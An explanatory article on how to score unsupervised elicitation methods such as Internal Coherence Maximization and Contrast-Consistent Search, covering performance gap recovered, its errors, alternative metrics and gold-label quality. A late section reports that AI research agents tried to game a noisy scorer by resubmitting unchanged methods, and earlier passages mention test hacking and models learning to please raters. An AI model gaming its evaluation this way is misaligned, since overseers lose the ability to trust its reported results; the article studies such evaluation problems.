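# Measuring unsupervised elicitation against gold labels and weak supervision

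## What label-free elicitation is and why scoring it needs labels

Unsupervised elicitation gets a pretrained language model to do a task without external labels. Usually the model labels a set of examples itself, and researchers then train or prompt it on those labels. The idea comes from work on how people could supervise AI systems whose output they cannot check. It is hard to measure because the tasks people want it for have no answer key.

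Developers steer today's models largely with human judgement. People write demonstrations for a model to imitate, or they rate its outputs and training reinforces what they rated highly. Both methods need people who can tell good work from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) Imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where no reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Human judgement can also fail on much smaller tasks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that PhD students and PhD holders get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. If such people supply the labels, a model that imitates them will reproduce their mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in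 Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model rewarded for pleasing them may learn mistakes they can't detect.

Elicitation relies on the hypothesis that pretraining has already given the model what it needs to judge the answers, so training only has to bring that out. For example, a model that can write complicated code plausibly also has information about whether a given piece of code follows the instructions. The hypothesis could hold for some tasks and fail for others.

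### Base models, prompts and probes

A base model is a language model that has had no training beyond pretraining on text. Given some text, it returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To use it as a classifier, researchers write the task as a text that stops just before the answer, then compare the probabilities of the possible answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) puts every task in the same format: a question, a claim, and the words "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". Three of its datasets recur throughout this literature. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is correct, and in Alpaca, it judges which of two assistant replies is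 more helpful and harmless.

Prompting changes only the text a model receives, not its weights. The usual terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds examples with answers, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. Wen and colleagues use as many examples as fit in the context window, 160 for Alpaca, and call this many-shot prompting.

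Fine-tuning updates a model's weights by training on labelled examples. A linear probe leaves those weights unchanged and uses activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, and training it means choosing the coefficients so that the sum separates, say, true statements from false ones.

Prompts, fine-tuning and supervised probes can all use labels from any source. A researcher can therefore keep the model and training procedure fixed, change only the labels, and attribute any difference in accuracy to them.

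### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues call their method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Given unlabelled examples x₁, x₂, …, it searches for labels y₁, y₂, … that fit together. A score with two parts measures how well a labelled set D fits together.

The part that does most of the work is mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and read off the probability the model gives to the hidden one. Do this for every example in turn and add up the logarithms:

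$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_{i}\log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)$$

Here θ stands for the pretrained model. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a sum close to zero means that the model can easily predict each label from the others. Labels that track a single concept the model already represents will score well, and random labels mostly won't. But labelling everything "True" can also score well, because after a hundred "True"s, another "True" is easy to predict.

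To block that, ICM also counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j)$$

The function c compares two labelled examples and returns 0 or 1. (The paper's text describes it as a check that the two labels are consistent, but the formula only works if c is 1 for a contradiction.) The rules behind it are simple ones. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true, and "A is better than B" cannot be true together with "B is better than A". The objective combines the two parts:

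$$U(D)=\alpha\cdot\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search is rejecting too many labels. They base this adjustment on the speed of the search on the training data, without using validation data.

Their appendix has a small example with four statements:

- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- x₂: honesty is more harmless than lying
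- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- x₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

("Hacking unit tests" means making code pass its automatic checks without doing the job.) Since x₁ and x₂ are opposites, they must get different labels, and so must x₃ and x₄. That leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. The paper gives no probabilities for the example, so this table uses invented ones to show the arithmetic.

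| Labels for x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Assumed probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability | Contradictions | U(D) at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row labels lying as harmless and cheating on tests as harmful. No single concept produces that pattern, so the labels predict one another badly. The second row reverses every label in the top row. Its labels are still consistent with one another, since a model that has just seen lying labelled harmless is somewhat more likely to predict the same label for cheating. The top row does better because the model has seen the word "harmless" often enough in pretraining to associate it with honesty and correct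 code. Wen and colleagues rely on the model assigning a higher probability to "True" for both x₂ and x₄ than to "False" for both.

The all-True row scores highest under these numbers, which is a weakness of the objective. The double sum counts each contradicting pair twice, so the penalty is 4, but at α = 50 it offsets only 0.08 of summed log-probability. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U(D) alone leaves substantial inconsistencies. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly, as follows.

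1. Pick eight examples at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions. With no labelled examples at all the model has too little to go on and performs near chance. Labelling the whole dataset at random, or with zero-shot predictions, often traps the search in a bad starting point.
2. Draw an example and give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given the current labelled set. The draw can land on an example that already has a label, so the search can correct early mistakes. Unlabelled examples with a logical tie to labelled ones get a higher chance of selection, for instance by a factor of 100.
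3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two examples and take the one with the highest U(D). The old label may be the one that changes. Without this step the search could turn away a correct label just for disagreeing with earlier wrong ones.
4. Compare U(D) before and after. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by some amount, keep the change anyway with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and with the number of steps taken so far.

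The rule in the last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. The probability of keeping a worse labelling is exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U(D) and the temperature T starts at 10 and falls with the logarithm of the step number. With the paper's settings, a labelling that lowers U(D) by 5 points is kept about 61% of the time at the first step and about 6% of the time at the hundredth. As the formula is written, each new example adds a negative term to U(D). U(D) therefore rises only if the new example makes the other labels more predictable by more than that amount, or removes contradictions. This probably explains why a large α makes the search reject so much.

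When the search ends, the labels it found serve as few-shot examples or fine-tuning data for a classifier, which then labels new examples.

All this is expensive. Checking a single new label means running the model once for every example labelled so far, so the total grows with the square of the dataset, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, work out. They needed hours on four H200 chips to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. (Bootstrapped prompting, which reuses the model's answers from one round as the few-shot examples of the next, avoids that growth.)

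For data too long to fit in a prompt, Wen and colleagues use a different procedure under the same name. The model first labels everything zero-shot. They then split the data into folds, fine-tune on all folds but one, relabel the remaining fold with the fine-tuned model, and repeat. Where labels clash, they keep the most confident one and change the others to match it. Anyone reading an "ICM" result should check which procedure produced it, since the two differ in how they start, measure predictability and repair contradictions.

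People still write the task description and the consistency rules. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their blog summary of the work, that the algorithm does not remove the need for this human input. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, goes further and classifies the full training pipeline as semi-supervised, although the search itself uses no labels.

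Nothing in U(D) refers to truth either. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer how a persona of some nationality or political affiliation would answer survey questions, where the "right" label is the one that best fits the persona's other values. ICM finds a coherent labelling, and whether that labelling is also correct depends on salience, meaning how readily the model identifies the intended concept as the one the examples are about.

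### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues, is the older method. It uses the model's activations rather than its outputs, so it could in principle succeed even where the model's stated answers are wrong. It assumes that the activations contain information about the correct answer, so a probe trained on correct labels would have to do well on them.

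Each yes-no question becomes two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No". The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets is just the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all questions:

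$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term enforces consistency by penalizing probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to one. A probe could bring this term to zero by answering 0.5 to everything. The right-hand term penalizes a lack of confidence, and it equals 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. Giving both statements a probability of 0 would bring the right-hand term to zero, but the consistency term would then equal 1. The whole loss is zero only when the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, or the reverse.

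The loss is the same for a probe that finds truth and one that finds falsehood, so someone has to decide which of the probe's outputs means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues describe a way to do this without labels in principle, using conjunctions of statements. In their evaluations, they report the better of the two possible accuracies, and they need correct labels to know which is better. ICM avoids this particular problem because its labels are the words "True" and "False", and the model already associates each word with one of the two sides.

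### Known answers as stand-ins for unknown ones

A high U(D) or a low CCS loss doesn't show how many labels are right. To find that out, researchers have to compare the labels with gold labels, which are the labels an experiment treats as the truth. But someone who has gold labels for a task could train on them instead of using an unsupervised method. The method is useful only for tasks without gold labels, where nobody can score it.

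*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is dangerous. Suppose a company uses elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The company has no correct labels to check the detector against, so if the detector is bad, the failure can go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong.

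So far, researchers have dealt with this by picking tasks whose answers they know and acting as if they didn't. In Canavan and colleagues' setup, the experimenter has a base model, unlabeled examples of the hard task, and labeled examples of a much easier one. During training, the method may not use the proportion of true and false examples in the hard set, information about which distracting features the examples contain, or even knowledge of whether every example has an objective answer. After training, the experimenter uses gold labels for a separate test set to count how often the method was right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in a footnote that their experiments also use true labels for scientific and evaluation purposes, though nobody would have them for a task beyond human ability.

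Such an experiment supports an argument by analogy, which has a known weakness. If people can supply gold labels for a task, they have probably written about similar tasks, and the model was trained on what they wrote. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A skill that no human has would leave no such record and might be harder to elicit. Canavan and colleagues add that the usual datasets are tidier than the real problems would be. A method that does well on a stand-in task has therefore probably been tested on something easier than the task it is meant for. The result is still useful, particularly when the method fails.

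Accuracy alone is hard to interpret even on a stand-in task, since 80% might be close to the best the model can do or far below it. Experimenters therefore also run the same model with labels from other sources. Gold labels are included only for comparison, because nobody facing the real task has them. Labels from humans, weak models or easier tasks are alternatives that someone facing the real task might use instead of label-free elicitation.

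Researchers compare the unsupervised method with the same model supervised on gold labels, whose performance serves as a ceiling because the supervision is correct. They often report the result as the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the gap between a lower baseline and this ceiling that the method closes.

Comparing the method with human labels shows whether it would improve on the usual practice of paying annotators. The comparison is informative only where human and gold labels differ. For Alpaca, Wen and colleagues use the dataset's training annotations, each made by one person, as the human labels, and score everything against a majority vote of four people.

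**Weak-model labels** simulate a supervisor who cannot label the task reliably. A small model, usually trained on gold labels, labels new examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. The choice here is whether to use the flawed supervision or discard it. Wen and colleagues see their approach as the special case of weak-to-strong training that ignores the weak supervisor.

Researchers use **easier-task labels** to test whether reliable supervision on tasks people can judge transfers to tasks they can't. Hase and colleagues, for example, train on high-school science questions and test on college ones. If such transfer works on the task that matters, a practitioner with good easy examples may not need labels generated by the model.

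## Calculating the performance gap recovered

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al.) introduced the performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how much of its ability a strong model shows when trained on a weaker model's labels. Calculating PGR requires three training runs.

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold labels. Its test score is the floor, f. This model then labels a fresh set of examples.
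2. Fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. Its test score is m, the score of the method under study.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on gold labels instead. Its test score is the ceiling, c.

$$P=\frac{m-f}{c-f}$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that matches the gold-trained model has a PGR of 1. PGR is a ratio of score differences, so it is the same whether scores are percentages or fractions, and whether they are accuracies or error rates. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of weak-to-strong training, defines PGR with errors instead of scores, which flips the signs of both the numerator and the denominator. Replacing accuracy with a metric that isn't a linear function of it, such as log loss, can change the result.

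Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, published all three scores for a pair of DeepSeek models on MATH, a set of hard maths problems. The weak supervisor, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, solved 11.4% of the test problems. The strong model has 67 billion parameters and solved 19.6% after training on gold labels. Trained on the weak model's answers in the ordinary way, it solved 16.8%:

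$$P=\frac{16.8-11.4}{19.6-11.4}=\frac{5.4}{8.2}=0.66$$

An accuracy of 16.8% is low, but the same model reached only 19.6% when trained on gold labels. Shi and colleagues then tried a two-stage method. They sampled ten answers per question from the weak model, kept the questions on which most of its answers agreed, and trained the strong model on those. They then used that trained model to answer the discarded questions, kept its consistent answers too, and trained the original strong model again on everything they had kept. The resulting model solved 21.8%, so the performance gap recovered was 10.4/8.2, or 1.27.

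### Values above 1 and below 0

A PGR above 1 means that the method scored higher than training on gold labels did. This can happen because the ceiling comes from one training run, which may not have elicited the model's full ability. A value above 1 can also be noise. Shi and colleagues used 500 test problems for these figures, and later rescored thirteen of their trained models on the larger test set of 5,000. The table below shows two of those models. The percentages in the left column are the share of the ten sampled answers that had to agree for a question to be kept.

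| Model | Score on 500 problems | PGR | Score on 5,000 problems | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4 | 0 | 9.34 | 0 |
| Strong model, gold labels | 19.6 | 1 | 20.12 | 1 |
| Strong model, first stage only (40%) | 19.6 | 1.00 | 17.58 | 0.76 |
| Strong model, both stages (30%, then 40%) | 21.8 | 1.27 | 20.9 | 1.07 |

Seven of the thirteen models had a PGR above 1 on the small set, and three did on the large one. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower values to the weak model's lower score on the larger set, but that can't be the main reason. The weak model's score is the floor, and a model that scores the same as its ceiling has a PGR of 1 whatever the floor is, so the lower floor can't explain the fall from 1.00 to 0.76. For the two-stage model, changing only the floor lowers the PGR from 1.27 to 1.21, and the rest of the drop comes from a higher ceiling and a lower score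 for the method.

Selection probably contributed too. The 1.27 is the highest score among twenty versions of the first and second stages tested on the 500 problems, and the highest of twenty noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. On the larger set, a different version scored highest, at 1.11.

A PGR below 0 means the method did worse than its floor. With a pair of Llama 3 models on the same 500 problems, the floor was 23.8 and the ceiling was 33.2. When Shi and colleagues kept only the questions on which all ten of the weak model's answers agreed, the student scored 22.6, for a PGR of −0.13. It solved six fewer problems than the supervisor.

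The size of a negative PGR is a poor guide to how bad the result was, because it also depends on the gap between floor and ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports two failures of ordinary weak-to-strong training with almost the same PGR. On a test of everyday moral judgement, where the gap was 7.5 points, Llama 3 8B finished 18.5 points below its Llama 2 supervisor, with a PGR of −2.44. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap was only one point, and the same student finished 2.4 points below a Mistral supervisor, with a PGR of −2.43.

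### When the floor exceeds the ceiling

If the floor is higher than the ceiling, the denominator is negative and the ratio ranks methods backwards. Guo and Yang found this with the Mistral supervisor on Hellaswag, a commonsense test. The supervisor scored 89.4%, and the strong model trained on gold labels scored 89.1%. Ordinary weak-to-strong training gave 86.6%. Restricting that training to the half of the questions where the supervisor's answers were most consistent gave 90.0%, the highest of the four scores. The formula would give the worst model a PGR of about +9.3 and the best one −2.0. Guo and Yang rightly call the metric invalid here and leave the cells blank, since there is no gap to recover and the methods should be compared by accuracy instead.

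However, an average of PGR over tasks leaves out the blank cells, which can hide poor results. On the moral judgement test, the Mistral supervisor also beat the ceiling, by 89.4% to 86.5%, so PGR is blank there too. The ordinary student's accuracy was 66.9%, 22.5 points below the supervisor's and the worst result in that set of comparisons.

### A floor for methods that use no supervisor

For weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's accuracy is a sensible floor because the student is trained on the supervisor's labels. A label-free method such as ICM doesn't use those labels, so measuring its progress from the same floor makes the result depend on a model that played no part in its training.

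Results from Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how much the choice of floor can matter. They trained one strong model, Qwen-14B, under two supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. The strong model's ceiling was 93.4% both times, while the GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.7% and the Qwen-1.8B supervisor 83.8%. If a label-free method got the same strong model to 88.1%, its PGR would be 0.82 with GPT-2 as the floor and 0.45 with Qwen-1.8B, even though the method used neither supervisor in training.

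The natural floor for a label-free method is the same model's score without training, usually with a zero-shot prompt. PGR then measures how much of the improvement available from gold labels the method achieved without them. With this floor, PGR is negative when training makes the model worse. Burns and colleagues found that on chess puzzles, some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model did zero-shot. Such a student can still have a positive PGR in the usual weak-to-strong calculation, which uses the supervisor's accuracy as the floor. However, a poor prompt can greatly lower the zero-shot score and so inflate every PGR computed from it.

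If two methods use the same floor f and ceiling c on a task, the more accurate one has the higher PGR, whatever the floor. Their PGRs differ by (m₁ − m₂)/(c − f), where m₁ and m₂ are their accuracies, so the floor does affect the size of the difference and how much the task counts in an average. A comparison between a label-free method and weak-to-strong training should therefore use one floor for both.

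### The error of the ratio

All three scores are estimates from a finite test set, and PGR inherits the error of each. For small errors, the effect follows from the derivatives of P. If the method's measured score is too high by e_m, P is too high by e_m/(c − f). A floor that is too high shrinks the numerator and the denominator together, and the net effect is −(1 − P)/(c − f) per point. A ceiling that is too high only enlarges the denominator, with an effect of −P/(c − f) per point. Together:

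$$\Delta P\approx\frac{e_m-(1-P)\,e_f-P\,e_c}{c-f}$$

If the three errors are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. With standard errors s_m, s_f and s_c for the method, floor and ceiling:

$$\mathrm{Var}(P)\approx\frac{s_m^2+(1-P)^2s_f^2+P^2s_c^2}{(c-f)^2}$$

If a method has P = 0.9 and every score has a standard error of one point, the sum in the numerator is 1 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 1.82, and its square root is 1.35 points. With a 30-point gap between floor and ceiling, the standard error of P is 0.045. With a 3-point gap, it is 0.45, and a 95% interval would run from about 0 to 1.8, which rules out very little.

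Estimating the performance gap recovered precisely requires a large test set when the gap is small. An accuracy near 80% has a standard error of one point on a test set of 1,600 items. For the 3-point gap, reducing the standard error of the performance gap recovered from 0.45 to 0.1 would take about twenty times as many items, or more than 32,000.

Experimenters can also use the formula to decide where to spend effort. When P is close to 1, error in the floor has little effect on it, while error in the ceiling affects it about as much as error in the method's score. Yet experimenters commonly run a new method several times and the ceiling only once.

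An accuracy p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the DeepSeek result, measured on 500 problems, this is 1.8 points for the method, 1.4 for the floor and 1.8 for the ceiling. The resulting PGR of 1.27 has a standard error of 0.36, so it is compatible with a method that falls well short of gold labels. The ordinary method's PGR of 0.66 has a standard error of 0.26. On 5,000 problems, the two-stage model's PGR is 1.07 with a standard error of 0.08, which suggests that the model roughly matched training on gold labels.

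### Resampling the test items

All three models normally answer the same test questions, so their scores are not independent. If the test set contains many easy questions, all three scores go up together. In the expression for ΔP, the coefficients 1, −(1 − P) and −P add up to zero, so an error that all three scores share cancels out. Suppose the standard errors are equal and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of P is then multiplied by √0.5, and the 0.45 in the 3-point example becomes 0.32. Correlation is likely in weak-to-strong training because students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agree with their supervisors at a rate higher than the supervisors' accuracy.

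A paired bootstrap accounts for this without estimating the correlations. Each repetition draws test items at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recomputes f, m, c and P from all three models' results on those items. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the P values form an interval. Resampling each model's results separately would break the pairing and bring back the independence assumption.

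The bootstrap also works better when the gap is small. The variance formula assumes that errors are small compared with c − f and always gives a symmetric interval, but the true distribution of a ratio with a small denominator is skewed, with a few enormous values. Some resamples may even put the ceiling at or below the floor. Quietly discarding them would hide evidence that the data can't support a ratio. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies why fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly, reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero. The same rule suits PGR, but only as a minimum, because a PGR can pass it and still be close to useless. For example, if the floor and ceiling have independent standard errors of one point, a 3-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.8, which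 just excludes zero.

Some datasets contain several candidate answers to the same question. Results on those answers are not independent, so the bootstrap should draw each question together with all its answers. Nadaf likewise treats the prompt as the unit because responses to the same prompt resemble each other.

Resampling items treats the trained models as fixed, so it misses the variation between random seeds. This matters particularly for ICM, which starts from eight randomly labelled examples. The bootstrap can include this variation if the method and the ceiling are each run with several seeds and a seed is drawn for each in every round. Estimating the spread takes at least two seeds, and even three give only a rough estimate. Readers of a published comparison seldom have the item-level results that a bootstrap needs, but they can apply the variance formula to the printed accuracies.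 This usually overstates the error somewhat.

### Averaging over tasks

The plain average of PGRs weights every task equally, however small its gap. Suppose one task has a 30-point gap and another a 3-point gap, both with P = 0.9 and a one-point standard error on each accuracy. The average has a standard error of 0.23, about five times that of the large-gap task alone. The small-gap task accounts for 99% of the average's variance.

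Averaging PGR across datasets can reverse a conclusion. With the Mistral supervisor, the consistency filter that Guo and Yang tested has a valid PGR on two of the four datasets. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it raised accuracy from a floor of 57.9% to 60.3%, against a ceiling of 60.9%, for a PGR of 0.79. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a floor of 11.6% to 10.5%, against a ceiling of 12.6%, for a PGR of −1.07. The average PGR is −0.14, which suggests that the student was worse than its supervisor overall, even though it gained 2.4 points on MMLU and lost only 1.1 on GSM8K.

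An alternative is to add up the points gained over all tasks and divide by the sum of the gaps:

$$P_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_k (m_k-f_k)}{\sum_k (c_k-f_k)}$$

This is the same as weighting each task's PGR by its gap. For Guo and Yang's two datasets, it gives 1.3/4.0, or about 0.33. In the example with gaps of 30 and 3 points, it reduces the standard error from 0.23 to 0.06. Tasks on which the ceiling lies slightly below the floor can stay in the sum, so nobody has to decide which results to drop. However, a task can have a large gap just because someone wrote a bad zero-shot prompt, and that task will then dominate the result. The scores also have to be in the same units.

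Burns and colleagues instead take the median over their 22 language tasks. A median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are, so a task with a tiny gap can't shift it much. But it also doesn't show how badly the method failed on the tasks below the middle. Those results may matter most for elicitation, so a report should give the individual scores alongside the median.

### Raw accuracy

PGR can be higher for the worse of two models. When Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2, it reached 77.9% on SciQ with a PGR of 0.46. With labels from Qwen-1.8B, it reached 88.1% with a PGR of 0.45. The second model is the better choice for someone who needs correct answers, but PGR measures how far the student got beyond the supervision it received.

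Similarly, Dong and colleagues found in simulations that PGR could fall as the weak supervisor was given more gold labels. They point out that the extra labels reduce the variance of the student's predictions, but also reduce that of the models it is compared with.

Raw accuracy is the right measure for choosing a model to use, for any task with a small gap, and wherever the floor exceeds the ceiling. It doesn't show how well the model could have done, but PGR does. PGR is most useful when the gap is wide and the question is how much of the model's ability a method elicits. A paper that reports PGR should also report f, m and c, because readers can calculate any ratio from those three values but can't recover them from PGR alone.

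### The outperforming ratio

People who turn to label-free elicitation may have a handful of gold labels after all. They would want to know whether the method beats simply training on those. Dong and colleagues define the outperforming ratio for the equivalent choice in weak-to-strong training:

$$\mathrm{OPR}=\frac{\text{error of the strong model trained on the few gold labels}}{\text{error of the weak-to-strong model}}$$

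The original ratio measures error as the average squared distance from the true function, but a classification error rate also works. If a model reaches 85% accuracy with 50 gold labels and 90% with the method, the ratio of error rates is 15/10, or 1.5. If the ratio is below 1, training directly on the gold labels works better and also takes less compute.

A method can have a positive PGR and still fail this test. Dong and colleagues simulated a regression problem in which they controlled how much the features used by the weak and strong models overlapped. When the overlap was large, the student did better than its supervisor but couldn't beat a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's gold labels. The student had inherited the supervisor's errors in the features they shared. When the overlap was small, the student beat the directly trained model at moderate numbers of gold labels,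 but did worse than it once there were enough of them.

The outperforming ratio is calculated without a ceiling, so a ceiling below the floor can't invalidate it. It becomes unstable when the method's own error is close to zero, and it doesn't measure how much ability remains to be elicited.

### The share of the distance to a perfect score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, replace the gold-trained ceiling with a perfect score. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, and measured each method on several benchmarks by the fraction it closed of the distance between the untrained model's score and 1:

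$$Q=\frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

This saves a training run and removes the ceiling's error from the calculation. The denominator is positive unless the untrained model is already perfect. Small differences in accuracy also no longer produce large scores. For example, Guo and Yang's PGR of −2.43 on GSM8K would become −0.03. However, Q's smaller standard error overstates the gain in precision. If the floor is 87%, the ceiling 90% and the method 89.7%, each with a standard error of one point, then PGR is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.45, and Q is 0.21 with a standard error of 0.10. Each standard error is about half of its estimate, so the two numbers give similarly strong evidence that the method helped.

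Q has a more basic drawback for elicitation, which is that it cannot separate missing ability from poor elicitation. It measures only how much of the task is solved. On MATH, Shi and colleagues' two-stage model closes 12% of the distance to a perfect score, and training on gold labels closes 9%. The more likely reason for these low values is that the model can't solve most of the problems. Q suits cases where a perfect score is a realistic target, as it may be for refusing jailbreaks, or where no one can train a credible ceiling.

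Chen and colleagues combine benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the K fractions and takes the K-th root. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 and a geometric mean of 0. If a method scores at or below the untrained model on any benchmark, its total is zero, so it has to improve on all of them. This guards against hiding one failure behind several successes, but noise on a single benchmark with little real improvement can reduce the whole score to zero. Noise can also raise a score, and Chen and colleagues found that some agents tried to cheat by resubmitting an unchanged method because random variation in the scorer might give it a higher score.

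## Setting the ceiling with gold labels

Errors in the gold labels affect the ceiling and every other score, because researchers also grade the test against those labels. The gold labels for the four main tasks in Wen and colleagues' test of ICM came from four different kinds of source, and each kind can be wrong in its own way.

### Where the labels come from

Some labels in TruthfulQA's answer key depend on a convention. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues quote a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The key gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label, which has to be "False" because only one answer can be right. The first three are wrong because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is presumably wrong because the key counts Istanbul as European, so a model that counts only cities wholly in Europe would lose a point for a defensible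 answer.

For GSM8K-verification, Wen and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem from language models and checked both the final answer and the steps. Comparing final answers is mechanical and fails only where the dataset's own answer is wrong. To check the steps, they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each solution with the worked one in the dataset. Claude could pass a solution that reached the right number through a bad step, or reject a valid solution because it took a different route. The step check also conflicts with a rule that Shrivastava and colleagues use on the same data, which gives two solutions the same label if their final answers match. If two solutions reach the correct answer but only one contains a bad step, that one's gold label should be "False" and the other's "True", so a method that follows the rule gets one of them wrong.

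Only Alpaca's test set has gold labels, which are majority votes among four people. Wen and colleagues therefore had no ceiling from training on gold labels, so they compared ICM with training on the single human annotations, and ICM did better. The "golden" Alpaca labels that Shrivastava and colleagues train on are apparently those same single annotations. The majority vote can also be wrong. If each person independently picks the better reply 75% of the time, and a coin toss settles two-against-two splits, the vote is right 84% of the time.

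The fourth task uses pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the model has to judge which one the man wrote. The gold labels come from the bloggers' self-reported genders. If one blogger in a pair misreported, both authors have the same gender and the pair has no right answer. Bloggers may also paste in other people's writing. Even a correct label can be impossible to predict from the text, so a gold-trained model that scores 80% may have used all the evidence in the posts.

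Random errors in the test labels do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a gold label is right with probability g, and its errors have nothing to do with the model's. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

$$ag+(1-a)(1-g)=(1-g)+(2g-1)\,a$$

With g = 0.84, a perfect model scores 84% and a model that is right 70% of the time scores about 64%. Since the expression is linear in a, the performance gap recovered does not change. But the measured gap between floor and ceiling shrinks to 68% of its true size, so the standard error of the ratio grows by roughly half.

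Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. If Claude regularly rejects valid but unusual solutions, a model trained on its verdicts can learn to reject them too, and will score higher on the test because the test labels contain the same errors. ICM doesn't use those verdicts, so it would make the same mistakes only if the base model already tended to. Part of any gap between ICM and the ceiling may therefore come from errors the gold-trained model has learned. Experimenters can estimate how large that part might be by having experts recheck the gold labels on the test items where the two models disagree.

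### ICM's scores

In the table, the ± figures give the spread of ICM's accuracy over repeated runs.

| Task | Use of the labels | Gold labels | ICM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | Fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Fine-tuning | 92.0 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Author gender | Many-shot prompting | 80.5 | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 0.8 |

Wen and colleagues used the base model Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, with 2,560 training and 2,971 test examples. For TruthfulQA they used Llama 3.1 70B, with 2,560 training and 1,000 test examples. The gold result on gender had a spread of 0.3. With their reported zero-shot scores as the floor, the performance gap recovered is 0.96 on GSM8K (floor 48%) and 0.97 on TruthfulQA (floor 60%).

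They describe these results as matching gold labels, which is fair, although ICM scored slightly lower in all three comparisons. If the two scores on a task are independent, sampling error alone gives the gap a standard error of about 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on TruthfulQA. The GSM8K result is then compatible with both no gap and a shortfall of about three points. The real error could differ somewhat because both models answered the same items and several items share a question.

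The TruthfulQA score may be too high because the consistency rule for that dataset relied on the answer key. The gender result has been hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on that task, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, and label accuracy rose to about 65% before falling to about 60%. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. These figures are for the labels, not for a model trained on them, but it's hard to see how training on labels that are 60% correct would lead to a score near 80%.

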